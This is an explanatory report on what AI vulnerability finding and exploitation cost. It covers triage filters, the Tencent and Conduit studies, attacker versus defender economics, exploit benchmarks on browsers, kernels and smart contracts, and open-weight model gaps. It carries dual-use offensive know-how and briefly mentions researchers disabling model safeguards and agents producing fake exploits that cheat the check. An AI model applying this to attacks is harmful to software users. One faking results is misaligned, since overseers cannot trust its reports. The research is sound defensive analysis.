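One of the 12 bug reports Mozilla published seems to have depended more on reasoning than on a crash. A hijacked process could make a more privileged part of the browser open any image it chose, which would help an attacker only if the image software also had a flaw. The agent had to work out which part of the browser should trust which data to see the danger. Mozilla says this kind of reasoning is difficult to automate.

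### Which flaws have a reliable test

How much human checking remains depends on whether a program can recognise the harm.

| What needs checking | What an automatic test can detect | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | The software uses memory it shouldn't | Whether an attacker could exploit the error |
| Injection flaws on a server | The attack reveals or uses a planted secret | Whether real installations are set up the same way |
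| Weak encryption or hashing | Usually nothing, because the software runs normally | Whether the algorithm is strong enough for its purpose |
| Logic flaws and broken access rules | A forbidden action succeeds, if somebody has stated the rule | What the rule should be |
| Reachability | The attack works on a test installation | Whether anybody runs the software that way |
| Severity | The kind of crash, or what the attack achieved | How much harm it would do to a particular organisation |

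Most of the flaws that attackers are known to use have good tests. Shakevsky and colleagues compared Antiproof with a 2025 list of the ten kinds of weakness that attackers exploited most, and Antiproof covers nine of them. It can recognise a successful attack on any of those nine, but its agent may not always find one.

The exception is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. Neither Antiproof nor Ulysses can test for it, because their oracles monitor only the server. Checking by reading works well for these flaws, at least in simple programs, where Xiong and Zhang's judge dismissed only 0.4% of them.

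Neither method works well for weak encryption. Software that uses it behaves normally, so an oracle has nothing to detect, and the judge dismissed most of the real cases. A conventional scanner can look for the names of weak algorithms, but one such scanner, CodeQL, also flagged every harmless program in this category.

Many logic flaws are easy to test once someone has written down the rule the software should follow. In the hospital example, a tester could plant a secret in one patient's file, log in as another patient and see whether the secret appears. But the hospital may allow a parent to read a child's file, and this exception might not appear in the code or the manual. Antiproof can add a check for a rule that its agent has inferred, but if that rule is wrong, the check can confirm a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

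Checking whether an attacker can reach a bug raises a similar problem. The projects that Shakevsky and colleagues scanned had no precise statement of which users and inputs to distrust, so the researchers had models infer this from the documentation. Even a test with a strict oracle therefore depends partly on a model's interpretation of that documentation. Some installations are also hard to reproduce for testing, for instance because they need special hardware or another company's login service.

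Maintainers can settle some of these questions, as curl's did when they classed most of one scanner's findings as ordinary bugs. But Shakevsky and colleagues warn that attackers sometimes exploit flaws that maintainers have disputed or considered out of scope.

### Models that find everything urgent

Even after a vulnerability is proved, an organisation must decide how urgently to respond. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could make this decision for 384 published vulnerabilities. The models read descriptions of the flaws, not the code, and judged whether attackers were already exploiting each flaw, whether an attack could run automatically, how much technical damage it would do, and how much it would harm the organisation and the public. Fixed rules turned the answers into one of four levels of urgency, from keeping watch to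 acting immediately.

The researchers compared the results with assessments from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's data doesn't cover harm to a particular organisation, so the researchers supplied that part themselves for an invented power plant, supermarket and leisure centre.

Across nearly 166,000 queries, all four models overrated the urgency of vulnerabilities more often than they underrated it, and three overrated it more often than they got it right. For the power plant, exact agreement with the reference was only slightly better than chance, at 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did best at recognising whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, which is often public knowledge, and worst at judging harm to the organisation.

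These were small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the size of their error is weak evidence about current ones. But newer systems have made the same kind of mistake. Agarwal's adversarial reviewers lowered the severity score in eight of nine cases, and Claude rated its findings in Anthropic's public ledger as more severe than maintainers did.

Running the software would correct only some of these ratings. A test can show that a flaw lets an outsider read a file on the hospital's server, but the harm depends on whether the file holds patient records or public information.

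## What does a confirmed vulnerability cost once checking is automated?

An automatic check usually costs far less than an expert's time, but it rejects some real vulnerabilities and passes some false ones. The cost of a confirmed vulnerability therefore depends on how often the check makes each mistake, how many of the candidates are real, and whether a person still examines those that pass.

### A $5 filter in front of a $200 check

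Suppose a tool reports 1,000 candidates, 10% of which are real, and a human check costs $200 for each candidate. A team that checks them all spends $200,000 and confirms 100 vulnerabilities, or $2,000 each, not counting the cost of generating the candidates.

Now suppose an automatic filter examines every candidate first, at $5 each. It keeps 90% of the real candidates and passes 5% of the false ones, so 90 real and 45 false candidates reach the team. The filter costs $5,000 and the 135 human checks cost $27,000, for a total of $32,000, or about $356 per confirmed finding. The team never sees the ten real bugs that the filter rejects.

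To put the filter into the earlier cost formula, write p for the precision of the original candidates, s for the share of real candidates the filter keeps, and q for the share of false candidates it passes. The precision of the filtered list, p′, is then:

p′ = ps / (ps + (1 − p)q)

If filtering one candidate costs c and a human check costs h:

cost per confirmed finding = c / (ps) + h / p′

In the example, the filter raises precision from 10% to 67%. The filter's share of the cost, the first term, is $56, and the human share is $300.

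The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Starting precision | Filter | Human checks | Confirmed | Real bugs lost | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | $2,000 |
| 10% | Keeps 90% of real, passes 5% of false | 135 | 90 | 10 | $356 |
| 10% | Keeps 90% of real, passes 20% of false | 270 | 90 | 10 | $656 |
| 10% | Keeps 50% of real, passes 5% of false | 95 | 50 | 50 | $480 |
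| 10% | Keeps 50% of real, passes 50% of false | 500 | 50 | 50 | $2,100 |
| 90% | None | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | $222 |
| 90% | Keeps 90% of real, passes 5% of false | 815 | 810 | 90 | $207 |

A filter that discards findings at random is worse than no filter, because the team pays for it and gains no precision. But a filter that loses half the real bugs still looks cheap at $480 per finding, because that figure excludes the lost bugs.

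Whether the lost bugs matter depends on what it would cost to recover them. The original filter discards 865 candidates. Checking those by hand would cost $173,000 and find ten real bugs, at $17,300 each, which few teams would pay. When 90% of the candidates are real, the same filter discards 185, of which 90 are real, and a team could recover those 90 for $411 each. At that precision the filter saves only $15 per finding, so most defenders would do better without it.

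Under this formula, an expensive filter can also help only so much, because the team pays to filter every candidate, real or not. That comes to about 11 filter runs per confirmed finding. If the filter ran a $100 test instead of a $5 one, the cost per confirmed finding would rise from $356 to $1,411. It makes sense to have a cheap reader screen the candidates first and to run costly tests only on those that pass.

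Even with a perfect $5 filter, a confirmed vulnerability would cost $250, because a person would still check each real finding once. The cost can fall below $200 only if the human check becomes cheaper or is removed.

### Filtering 433 alarms at Tencent

Few studies have measured both sides of this calculation in a company. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did so with alarms from the advertising division of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Tencent runs its own static analyser on every code change. A developer examines each alarm, and a second reviewer checks those the developer calls false. Five employees told the researchers that each round of review takes about ten minutes.

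The researchers collected 433 alarms that reviewers had already judged, of which 105 were real. The alarms were for three kinds of ordinary bug, such as dividing by zero, which are not necessarily vulnerabilities. They left out many false alarms because the surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable. With those included, more than 90% of the analyser's alarms were false.

The best filter was LLM4PFA, which some of the same researchers developed earlier. It uses static analysis to work out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, then uses a language model to judge whether they can all hold at once. With Claude Opus 4, it kept 88% of the real bugs and passed 6% of the false alarms. Those rates are close to the invented filter's above, but LLM4PFA cost 12 cents per alarm instead of $5.

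We can roughly estimate the whole cost from these figures. Without a filter, reviewers would spend ten minutes on each real alarm and 20 on each false one, for a total of about 127 hours, or 72 minutes per real bug. The filter would leave about 92 real alarms and 20 false ones, reducing review time to about 14 minutes per real bug. At $100 an hour for reviewers, the cost of a confirmed bug would fall from $121 to about $24, including 56 cents for the model. The filter would also discard 13 real bugs.

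The supporting software made more difference than the model. When the researchers simply asked Claude Opus 4 about each alarm, it kept 83% of the real bugs but also 74% of the false alarms. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a $5 filter with those error rates would reduce the cost per finding only from $2,000 to $1,865.

A filter can also shorten the remaining human checks. LLM4PFA and the other model-based methods output explanations with their verdicts, and Du and colleagues report that these explanations cut the average check from about ten minutes to three. A similar cut in the example would lower the cost of a human check from $200 to $60, and the cost per finding from $356 to $146. This would save more than a perfect filter alone. A hurried reviewer may accept a persuasive explanation that is wrong, although Du and colleagues found that even partly inaccurate explanations helped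 people locate the issue.

Du and colleagues suggest letting the filter replace one of the two rounds of review, rather than removing people altogether. Tencent's reviewers are supposed to miss as little as possible, and none of the LLM4PFA combinations kept the 90% of real bugs that companies expect. The tested models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Twenty-four configurations, one codebase

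The Tencent study started with another tool's alarms. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured the cost when AI models find the vulnerabilities as well. They compared 24 configurations, each a model paired with the agent software that runs it, on a production system they call Conduit, which passes requests from applications to AI models from several providers. Although Conduit's source code was public, its vulnerabilities had not been published, so the models could not have remembered them from reports.

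Each configuration scanned about 150 files twice with DeepSec, an open-source tool. DeepSec selects files by searching for suspicious patterns, and an agent investigates them and reports its findings. The same model then reviews each finding in a new session and drops those that fail the review.

Galea Curmi and Wilde checked the surviving reports more strictly by merging reports of the same flaw, having a model from a different family review new findings, and requiring a test that demonstrated the problem on a local copy. The *false-report rate* is the share of a configuration's surviving findings that failed these checks or remained unresolved, so one minus this rate is the precision of the self-filtered list.

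The rate ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%, and running the models cost between $0.01 and $2.90 per confirmed security finding. That cost covers the search and each model's review of its own work, but not the merging, the independent review, the tests or any human time.

The last column of the table adds a hypothetical human check of every report at $200, using the formula above.

| Model | Confirmed security findings per scan | False-report rate | Model cost per finding | Cost with human checks |
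|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50 | 5.5% | $0.50 | $212 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 | $213 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 | $224 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 46.5 | 12.8% | $2.90 | $232 |
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 | $236 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 | $253 |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 | $306 |

When a person checks every report, the price of the model hardly matters. Gemini-3.5-Flash costs 290 times as much to run per finding as Gemma-4-31B, but with human checking included, each finding would cost $20 less because fewer of its reports are false. Precision matters much less than in the example that started at 10%, but the most and least precise configurations still differ by $94 per finding.

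The most precise configuration used DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and 94.5% of its security findings proved true. An earlier version, 0423, had a false-report rate of 26.3% and cost twice as much per finding.

This precision came with lower recall. The newer version confirmed 50 vulnerabilities per scan, compared with 69 for the older one. Of the 100 reports it rejected when reviewing its own findings, later checks found that 66 were true. Many rejected reports in the study repeated a finding that the model had kept, but even allowing for this, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 discarded about 23% of the distinct real flaws it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol discarded less than 2%, and its false-report rate was almost as low as DeepSeek's.

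Galea Curmi and Wilde examined the discarded reports of 12 configurations in this way. Of 4,434 real findings, which include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, the configurations kept 3,979 and wrongly discarded 455, or about 10%, the same share that the invented filter loses.

### Buying recall with more scans

The researchers confirmed 265 distinct vulnerabilities across all the scans. The best configuration, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them in its two runs. Each of 38 vulnerabilities was found by only one configuration. Results also varied between runs, with a single scan finding, on average, between 68% and 91% of what the same configuration found in two.

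A team that wants to find more vulnerabilities can therefore run more models cheaply. The published costs of all 48 scans add up to about $2,600, or roughly $10 for each of the 265 vulnerabilities. The extra scans would also produce more reports. Each new false report would take as much work to check by hand as a real one, and some reports would repeat known findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde describe matching reports to one another as the hardest part of scaling up their study, because models often describe the same flaw in different words or bundle several flaws into one report.

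Giving a model more information about the code can also shift costs between running the model and checking its reports. In a second experiment, the researchers compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions call each other. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 confirmed no more vulnerabilities and cost nine cents more per finding, but its false-report rate fell from 10% to 5.3%. If each check costs $200, that would save about $11 per finding. GLM-5.1 confirmed 38% more vulnerabilities, but its false-report rate rose from 13.3% to 29.4%, so each finding would cost about $53 more. The bill for running the models doesn't include these changes in checking costs. Each model was run only twice with each prompt, and results varied widely between runs.

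The costs might be quite different for other programs or languages, since Conduit is one program in one language. The agent software also differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of the models themselves. Some costs are estimates because some models ran under a subscription or for free.

A finding could count as confirmed here without Conduit's maintainers accepting it. They might tolerate some of the risks, or have protections outside the code that the models had no access to. If they classed half of the confirmed findings as ordinary bugs, as curl's maintainers did with most of one scanner's reports, each remaining vulnerability would cost twice as much.

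### The price of a working exploit

A report that passes a model's review costs much less than a vulnerability with a working exploit. Anthropic's attempts to exploit its Firefox findings in early 2026 cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, or about $2,000 each, according to Pesoli and colleagues.

By then, automatic systems could prove and repair flaws under competition conditions. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems to find, prove and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to results DARPA published in August 2025, the systems found most of the flaws the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones.

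In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a much larger effort on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. OpenAI's agents looked for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. They searched for candidates, validated them, assessed whether they were exploitable and wrote patches, all in separate stages. In one run, they validated 948 vulnerabilities at an API cost of $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the agents built a working exploit for each and that the cost was roughly $1,280 per vulnerability.

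That figure is about 2,500 times what DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 cost per finding on Conduit, but it pays for much more. The Linux kernel is a harder target because experts and fuzzers have examined it for decades, and the price includes an exploit and a proposed patch. The figure is the cost of a whole run divided by the number of successes, so it should also cover the candidates that failed. It doesn't include the work of the people who built and supervised the system, or of the kernel maintainers who must review the patches. The model was unreleased, so outsiders could not have bought the same run at that price.

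The cost of finding a vulnerability can be very misleading if it leaves out the failed runs. Anthropic reported that the run in which Mythos found a notable flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole campaign of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. It produced several dozen findings, which Pesoli and colleagues interpret as 24 to 48. That works out to at most $417 to $833 per finding, before any human validation.

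The same caution applies to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, a study by a company that sells AI security testing. Xint tested whether seven publicly available models could find one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In May 2026 no model found it, in July one found it for $43, and in September one found it for $4. Xint knew where the flaw was, but someone searching for new flaws would also pay to scan code that contains none. The study is therefore better evidence of how fast the price of searching is falling than of what finding a new vulnerability costs.

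| Source | Measured cost | What it covers | Human time included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | $0.0011 to $0.12 per alarm | A model's verdict on an existing alarm | No |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | $0.01 to $2.90 per confirmed vulnerability | Search and the model's review of its own findings | No |
| Xint | $4 for one vulnerability | A successful search for a flaw that Xint already knew | No |
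| Pesoli and colleagues, on Mythos | At most $417 to $833 per finding | A campaign of 1,000 runs, including failures | No |
| Pesoli and colleagues, on Firefox | About $2,000 per exploit | Attempts to exploit known flaws in a weakened browser | No |
| OpenAI | About $1,280 per vulnerability | Search, validation, exploit and patch | No |

### Which cost dominates

These measurements all exclude human time, which is usually the largest cost where people still check the results. In the Tencent estimate, the model accounts for about 2% of the cost of a confirmed bug. On Conduit, a scan with DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 cost about $25, while checking its roughly 53 findings at $200 each would cost more than $10,000.

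*Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan* (Smith, 2026) cites a similar ratio from Contrast Security, a security vendor. The company estimates that scanning two million lines of code costs about $315 and triaging the results costs $128,000, which would pay for 640 checks at $200 each. This is a vendor's figure reported second-hand, and the triage cost would fall sharply if an automatic filter removed most of the false candidates first.

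The split between human and computing costs is different when a machine proves each flaw by exploiting it. If a person spent $200 confirming each of OpenAI's 948 vulnerabilities, those checks would make up about 14% of the total cost, and finding and proving the flaws would make up the rest. But computing costs are falling quickly, unlike expert wages. If the cost of finding and proving the flaws fell by a factor of ten, to $128 per vulnerability, the same $200 check would make up 61% of the total.

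Cheaper models therefore make any remaining human check a larger share of the total cost, which gives people a stronger reason to shorten or skip it. In the example with the $5 filter, someone who used all 135 surviving candidates without a human check would pay $56 for each real vulnerability instead of $356, but a third of the candidates would be false.

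## Do attackers need to check as much as defenders?

The harm from those false candidates depends on who is using the list. A maintainer who acts on one changes code that was fine and may break it, while an attacker who tries to exploit one loses some time and moves on. A defender also has to check the whole list, whereas an attacker may be able to stop at the first usable bug.

### One bug or all fifty

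Suppose a program contains 50 real bugs, a tool reports all of them along with some false alarms, and each check takes two hours. An attacker who picks candidates at random needs about 1/p checks to find a real bug, where p is precision. A defender checks every candidate.

| Precision | Candidates | Attacker's checks | Attacker's hours | Defender's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 2,000 |
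| 20% | 250 | 5 | 10 | 500 |
| 90% | 56 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 111 |

Raising precision from 5% to 90% cuts each side's checking time by about 94%. The defender saves more hours (1,889 compared with 38) but still has 50 times as much checking to do as the attacker. The defender must also fix 50 bugs. If each fix takes 20 hours, the defender's total time for checking and fixing falls from 3,000 hours to 1,111, a saving of only 63%.

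The attacker's 20 checks are an average. At 5% precision, about half of attackers would find a real bug within 14 checks, but one in 20 would need more than 58.

Defenders can make an attacker's work harder without finishing the list. Suppose they have fixed 45 of the 50 bugs when an attacker runs the same tool on the updated program. At 5% precision, the five remaining bugs are mixed in with 950 false alarms, and the attacker needs about 160 checks, or 320 hours, to find one. At 90% precision, there are only five or six false alarms, and the attacker finds a bug in about four hours. A partial clean-up therefore offers much less protection when the tool is more precise.

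### Real bugs that an attacker can't use

An attacker needs a bug that can be exploited, and a confirmed bug may do nothing worse than crash the program. Pesoli and colleagues therefore include in their cost formula the share of real vulnerabilities that open a credible line of attack. If p is the share of reports that are real and e is the share of real vulnerabilities that are exploitable, an attacker needs about 1/(pe) checks to find a usable bug. If one real bug in ten is exploitable, an attacker who needs 20 checks to find a real bug needs about 200 to find a usable one.

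The attacker also has to find out which real bugs are exploitable, usually by trying to exploit them. If a check takes h hours and an attempt at an exploit takes x hours, the expected time is:

hours per working exploit = h / (pe) + x / e

The table uses two hours for a check and 20 for an attempt, and assumes that the attacker doesn't run out of candidates.

| Precision | Exploitable share | Hours of checking | Hours of exploit attempts | Total |
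|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 90% | 100% | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 5% | 10% | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 90% | 10% | 22 | 200 | 222 |

When few bugs are exploitable, an attacker with a low-precision tool spends hundreds of hours instead of dozens. But once precision reaches 90%, the attacker spends nine-tenths of that time trying to write exploits, so a more precise tool would hardly help, and the attacker would gain more from getting better at writing exploits.

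AI models have improved quickly at turning vulnerabilities into exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the V8 browser engine and other open-source software. A model receives a vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn them into an exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with 15 of them (1.7%) and Mythos Preview with 157 (17.5%). At these rates, an attacker would need to try about six real bugs per working exploit with Mythos Preview, compared with about 60 with Opus 4.6. The success rate would probably be lower against real targets, because the benchmark switched off some security protections.

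Mythos also broke into 69 of the test systems through a flaw other than the one it was given. These don't count as full successes on the benchmark, but they would be just as useful to an attacker.

The fact that only some bugs are exploitable does less to reduce a defender's work. If five of the 50 bugs are exploitable, an attacker needs only one of them, but the defender can't safely ignore the other 45 until someone works out which five are exploitable. Mozilla usually skips that work and treats memory errors as exploitable.

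Attackers may need recall as well as precision, because many real bugs are useless to them. Suppose someone wants to break into one particular program with ten vulnerabilities, each of which has a 10% chance of being exploitable. A tool with 40% recall finds four of them, which gives a 34% chance that at least one is usable. A tool with 80% recall finds eight and raises the chance to 57%. Recall matters less to a criminal who would rob any of a thousand companies, because they can try another program.

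Some attacks also require more than one bug. An attacker targeting a browser, for example, usually has to find and exploit one bug to run code inside the sandbox and another to escape it.

### The scammer's false positives

Attackers also face false positives when they choose whom to attack. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) defines an attacker's true positives as people who are attacked successfully and false positives as people who are attacked but yield nothing. An attack that costs $20 in time and earns $2,000 when it works is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 1%. When potential victims are rare, the attacker can profitably approach only the people who look most promising, and so misses most of the other potential victims.

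In one of Herley's examples, making potential victims ten times rarer means the attacker finds 1,000 times fewer of them. Rarity accounts for a factor of ten. The other factor of 100 arises because the attacker can profitably pursue a much smaller fraction of the remaining victims.

This explains why scammers send absurd emails about West African riches. Most people laugh at them and don't reply, so the scammer doesn't waste time on people who would never pay. The story is a high-precision filter because the few who do reply are unusually gullible.

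The same reasoning applies to candidate vulnerabilities. A candidate is worth testing if its chance of leading to a working exploit exceeds the cost of the test divided by the value of the exploit. If an exploit is worth $20,000 and an expert's check costs $200, the chance must be at least one in 100. With a $5 automatic test, one in 4,000 is enough. The argument is therefore weaker for bugs when testing is cheap, but it still applies to a scammer who must correspond with each victim personally.

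Herley also argues that scammers can't make money until they learn to recognise likely victims, which they can learn only by finding many victims. Bug hunters can avoid this problem by practising on the thousands of vulnerabilities that others have published.

The problem returns when an attacker has an exploit and needs somewhere to use it. In the photo-library example, only some hospitals run a vulnerable version with the rare format switched on. If few do and the attacker can't tell which, most attempts will fail, even if the attacker is certain the bug is real.

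### One chance to get in

A failed attempt against a real target can expose the flaw as well as waste the attacker's time. If the attacker's photo crashes the hospital's website, staff may examine the file and report the flaw to the library's maintainers. If the maintainers then release a patch, the attacker could lose the ability to use the flaw against every other organisation that installs it.

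For this reason, attackers may need stronger proof than defenders. A maintainer can confirm a bug with a test that works one time in ten, but an exploit that unreliable is little use to an attacker who gets a single attempt. The chance of failure also grows with each step, so an attack with three steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds only about 51% of the time. Cheng and colleagues note that reliability is often critical for exploits on the market, because a buyer may have only one chance to use them.

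Attackers also have reason to avoid poor candidates because pursuing them wastes labour. Pesoli and colleagues describe how a team may spend months without finding a suitable bug, find one that gives too little control, or build an exploit that the target's defences block. They also cite a 2017 study by RAND, a US research institute, that treated zero-days and their exploits as assets that can last for years. Such an asset can be worth months of expert work, but attackers don't want to spend that time on a bug that doesn't exist.

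Most of these failures, however, happen after the team has confirmed that a bug is real, so a tool with higher precision would not prevent them. Skilled attackers therefore seem to have been limited less by false candidates than by the difficulty of turning real bugs into reliable exploits.

AI is now reducing that difficulty too. Cheng and colleagues tested models on ExploitBench, which contains 41 patched flaws in V8. All the models could trigger flaws, but with the benchmark's standard agent software, only Mythos gained full control of V8's process, succeeding on 21 of the 41. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos built one that worked almost every time. It used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once discussed with the developer of an earlier exploit. They had dismissed the plan as too complicated.

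AI may also shorten the time an exploit stays useful. If several people find the same flaw within weeks, as happened with PHP in October 2026, the first finder has less time to make the checking worthwhile.

### Tests that the target never sees

Attackers can test much of the world's software in private. Anyone can install Firefox or Windows on a spare machine and use a test oracle to check thousands of candidate vulnerabilities there. A false candidate uses some computing time, and the eventual target sees none of the failures.

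The attacker can measure an exploit's reliability in the same way. ExploitBench replays the more advanced exploits with data arranged differently in memory each time, so an exploit that depends on one lucky arrangement fails. No person or model has to judge the result.

An attacker can also discard candidates much more freely than a defender. In the example from the previous section, 10% of 1,000 candidates were real and a human check cost $200. Suppose a filter costs 12 cents per candidate, keeps 90% of the real ones and passes 5% of the false ones. The team then confirms 90 bugs at about $301 each. A stricter filter might keep only 10% of the real candidates and pass one false candidate in 1,000. The team would then confirm only ten bugs, at about $230 each. The strict filter is better for an attacker who needs one bug, but a defender who used it would leave 90 bugs in the software.

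Attackers find it harder to test in private when only the target has a copy of the software. If a hospital commissions its own booking site, an outsider has no copy to practise on and has to run every test on the hospital's server. Even an attacker with a copy of a widely used program may not know the target's settings, which defenders can reproduce on a private copy. False positives are therefore a bigger obstacle to someone attacking a unique website than to someone looking for a flaw in a browser.

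### When stolen money is the test

Smart contracts make automatic checking especially easy. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. Since the code and balances are usually public, an attacker can copy a contract with its exact settings and run an attack in a simulation. If the attacker's simulated balance goes up, the flaw is exploitable, and the increase is roughly what it is worth.

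Anthropic used this in SCONE-bench, a benchmark it introduced in December 2025. A model receives a smart contract, looks for a vulnerability and writes an exploit that steals as much simulated money as possible. Cheng and colleagues updated the benchmark in May 2026 with 12 contracts whose real-world exploits became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos exploited all 12, with up to eight attempts at each, and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

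Mythos earned more mainly because it was the only model to exploit every contract. A model that also suggested a hundred false flaws would have lost only the cost of simulating them.

Simulated revenue has also grown faster than Anthropic expected. It doubled every 1.1 months across models before Claude Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since, though Anthropic had predicted that growth would eventually level off. Revenue from these 12 contracts can't grow much more, because Mythos already exploits all of them and a better model could only take more money from each.

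The benchmark doesn't show how profitable it would be to attack unknown contracts, because real attackers had already stolen from all 12 of its contracts. Someone searching for new victims would also pay to scan sound contracts. Suppose a scan costs $3, and one contract in 500 has a flaw that the model can exploit. Each success costs an average of $1,500 in scans, so an attacker profits if the average theft exceeds $1,500. This ignores the risks of going to prison and of another attacker exploiting the flaw first.

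If owners pay security researchers 10% of the money at risk, a researcher who scans the same contracts breaks even only when the average contract holds $15,000. For an owner who scans a single contract, spending $3 to remove a one-in-500 chance of losing everything is worthwhile if the contract holds more than $1,500, which is also the attacker's threshold. Both sides use the same tool and the same test, so outside defenders are at a disadvantage in this example because they earn so little from each bug.

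### Patches as confirmed findings

An attacker can also let defenders do the checking, because a published patch confirms a flaw and shows where it was. A list of security patches therefore has close to 100% precision. Security researchers call a publicly known flaw an *N-day* vulnerability.

Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to take rare expertise. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched vulnerabilities. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do alone.

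They gave the models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites. A test counted as successful only if it crashed the old version but not the patched one. They then used 21 patches for the Windows kernel. There was no source code for these, so the models had to compare the compiled programs, with help from Microsoft's short public descriptions of the flaws.

| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox | Windows |
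|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time to trigger all of these flaws | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Cost of triggering them | not given | about $2,200 |
| Cost of the exploits | not given | $15,700 |

Mythos needed about 2.3 Firefox patches or 2.6 Windows patches for each working exploit. If it started from unverified candidates, only 5% of which were real bugs, and exploited the real ones at the same rate as for Firefox, it would need about 45 candidates per exploit.

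Once attackers have a patch, most of their remaining work is writing the exploit. On Windows, triggering a flaw cost about $122, while a working exploit cost about $2,000. Other models could do much of the triggering. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the Firefox flaws and 15 of the Windows flaws, but it wrote only two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Microsoft assumes human attackers when it rates flaws, so Xiao and colleagues think the ratings may need to change.

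Automatic checking still had to guard against fake exploits. After each Windows exploit ran on a fresh machine, another model checked it for cheating, such as an exploit that replaced the command that reports which user is logged in. An attacker who left agents to work alone would need a similar safeguard, or might discover that an exploit was fake only in the middle of an attack.

Xiao and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that the binding constraint on this kind of attack is now "just a few thousand dollars and API access". They switched off the models' safeguards and tested only Firefox's JavaScript engine, not the complete browser. The Windows flaws help only someone who already has limited access to the computer. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that a real attacker must find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which they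 measured.

Firefox's fixes appear in a public code repository before users receive them, and the median gap was 19 days for the patches in the test. Mythos wrote its first exploit within an hour, which would have left an attacker about 18 days before the release. But the researchers had also given the models help that an attacker might lack, by picking out the security fixes and saying how severe each flaw was. Someone watching the repository would first have to separate those fixes from ordinary code changes, and would again have to deal with false positives.

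A later experiment suggests that models can do without such help. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested an open-weight model on six Firefox releases, giving it only the information that was public when each came out. The model developed attacks against them, according to Lbath and colleagues.

Low precision in AI bug finders does little to hold back attackers who learn of flaws from patches, though these attackers can't choose which flaws defenders find.

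### When open-weight models catch up

The model in Epoch AI's experiment was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't do this once an attacker has downloaded an open-weight model. How long attackers must wait for Mythos-like abilities therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind.

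Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the downloadable version for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. On a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to Anthropic figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. That difference could be due to chance. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected Mythos-level models to become widely available in six to 12 months, but by this measure one arrived in about three.

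Other comparisons show a larger gap:

- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged an earlier model, GLM-5.2, similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months before it. CAISI later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, according to Lbath and colleagues.
- The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
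- Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on its own index, as reported by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- Lbath and colleagues found an average gap of about eight months across 12 security benchmarks.

These evaluators used different tests and sometimes different models, so the figures needn't agree. None of them supports a gap of several years.

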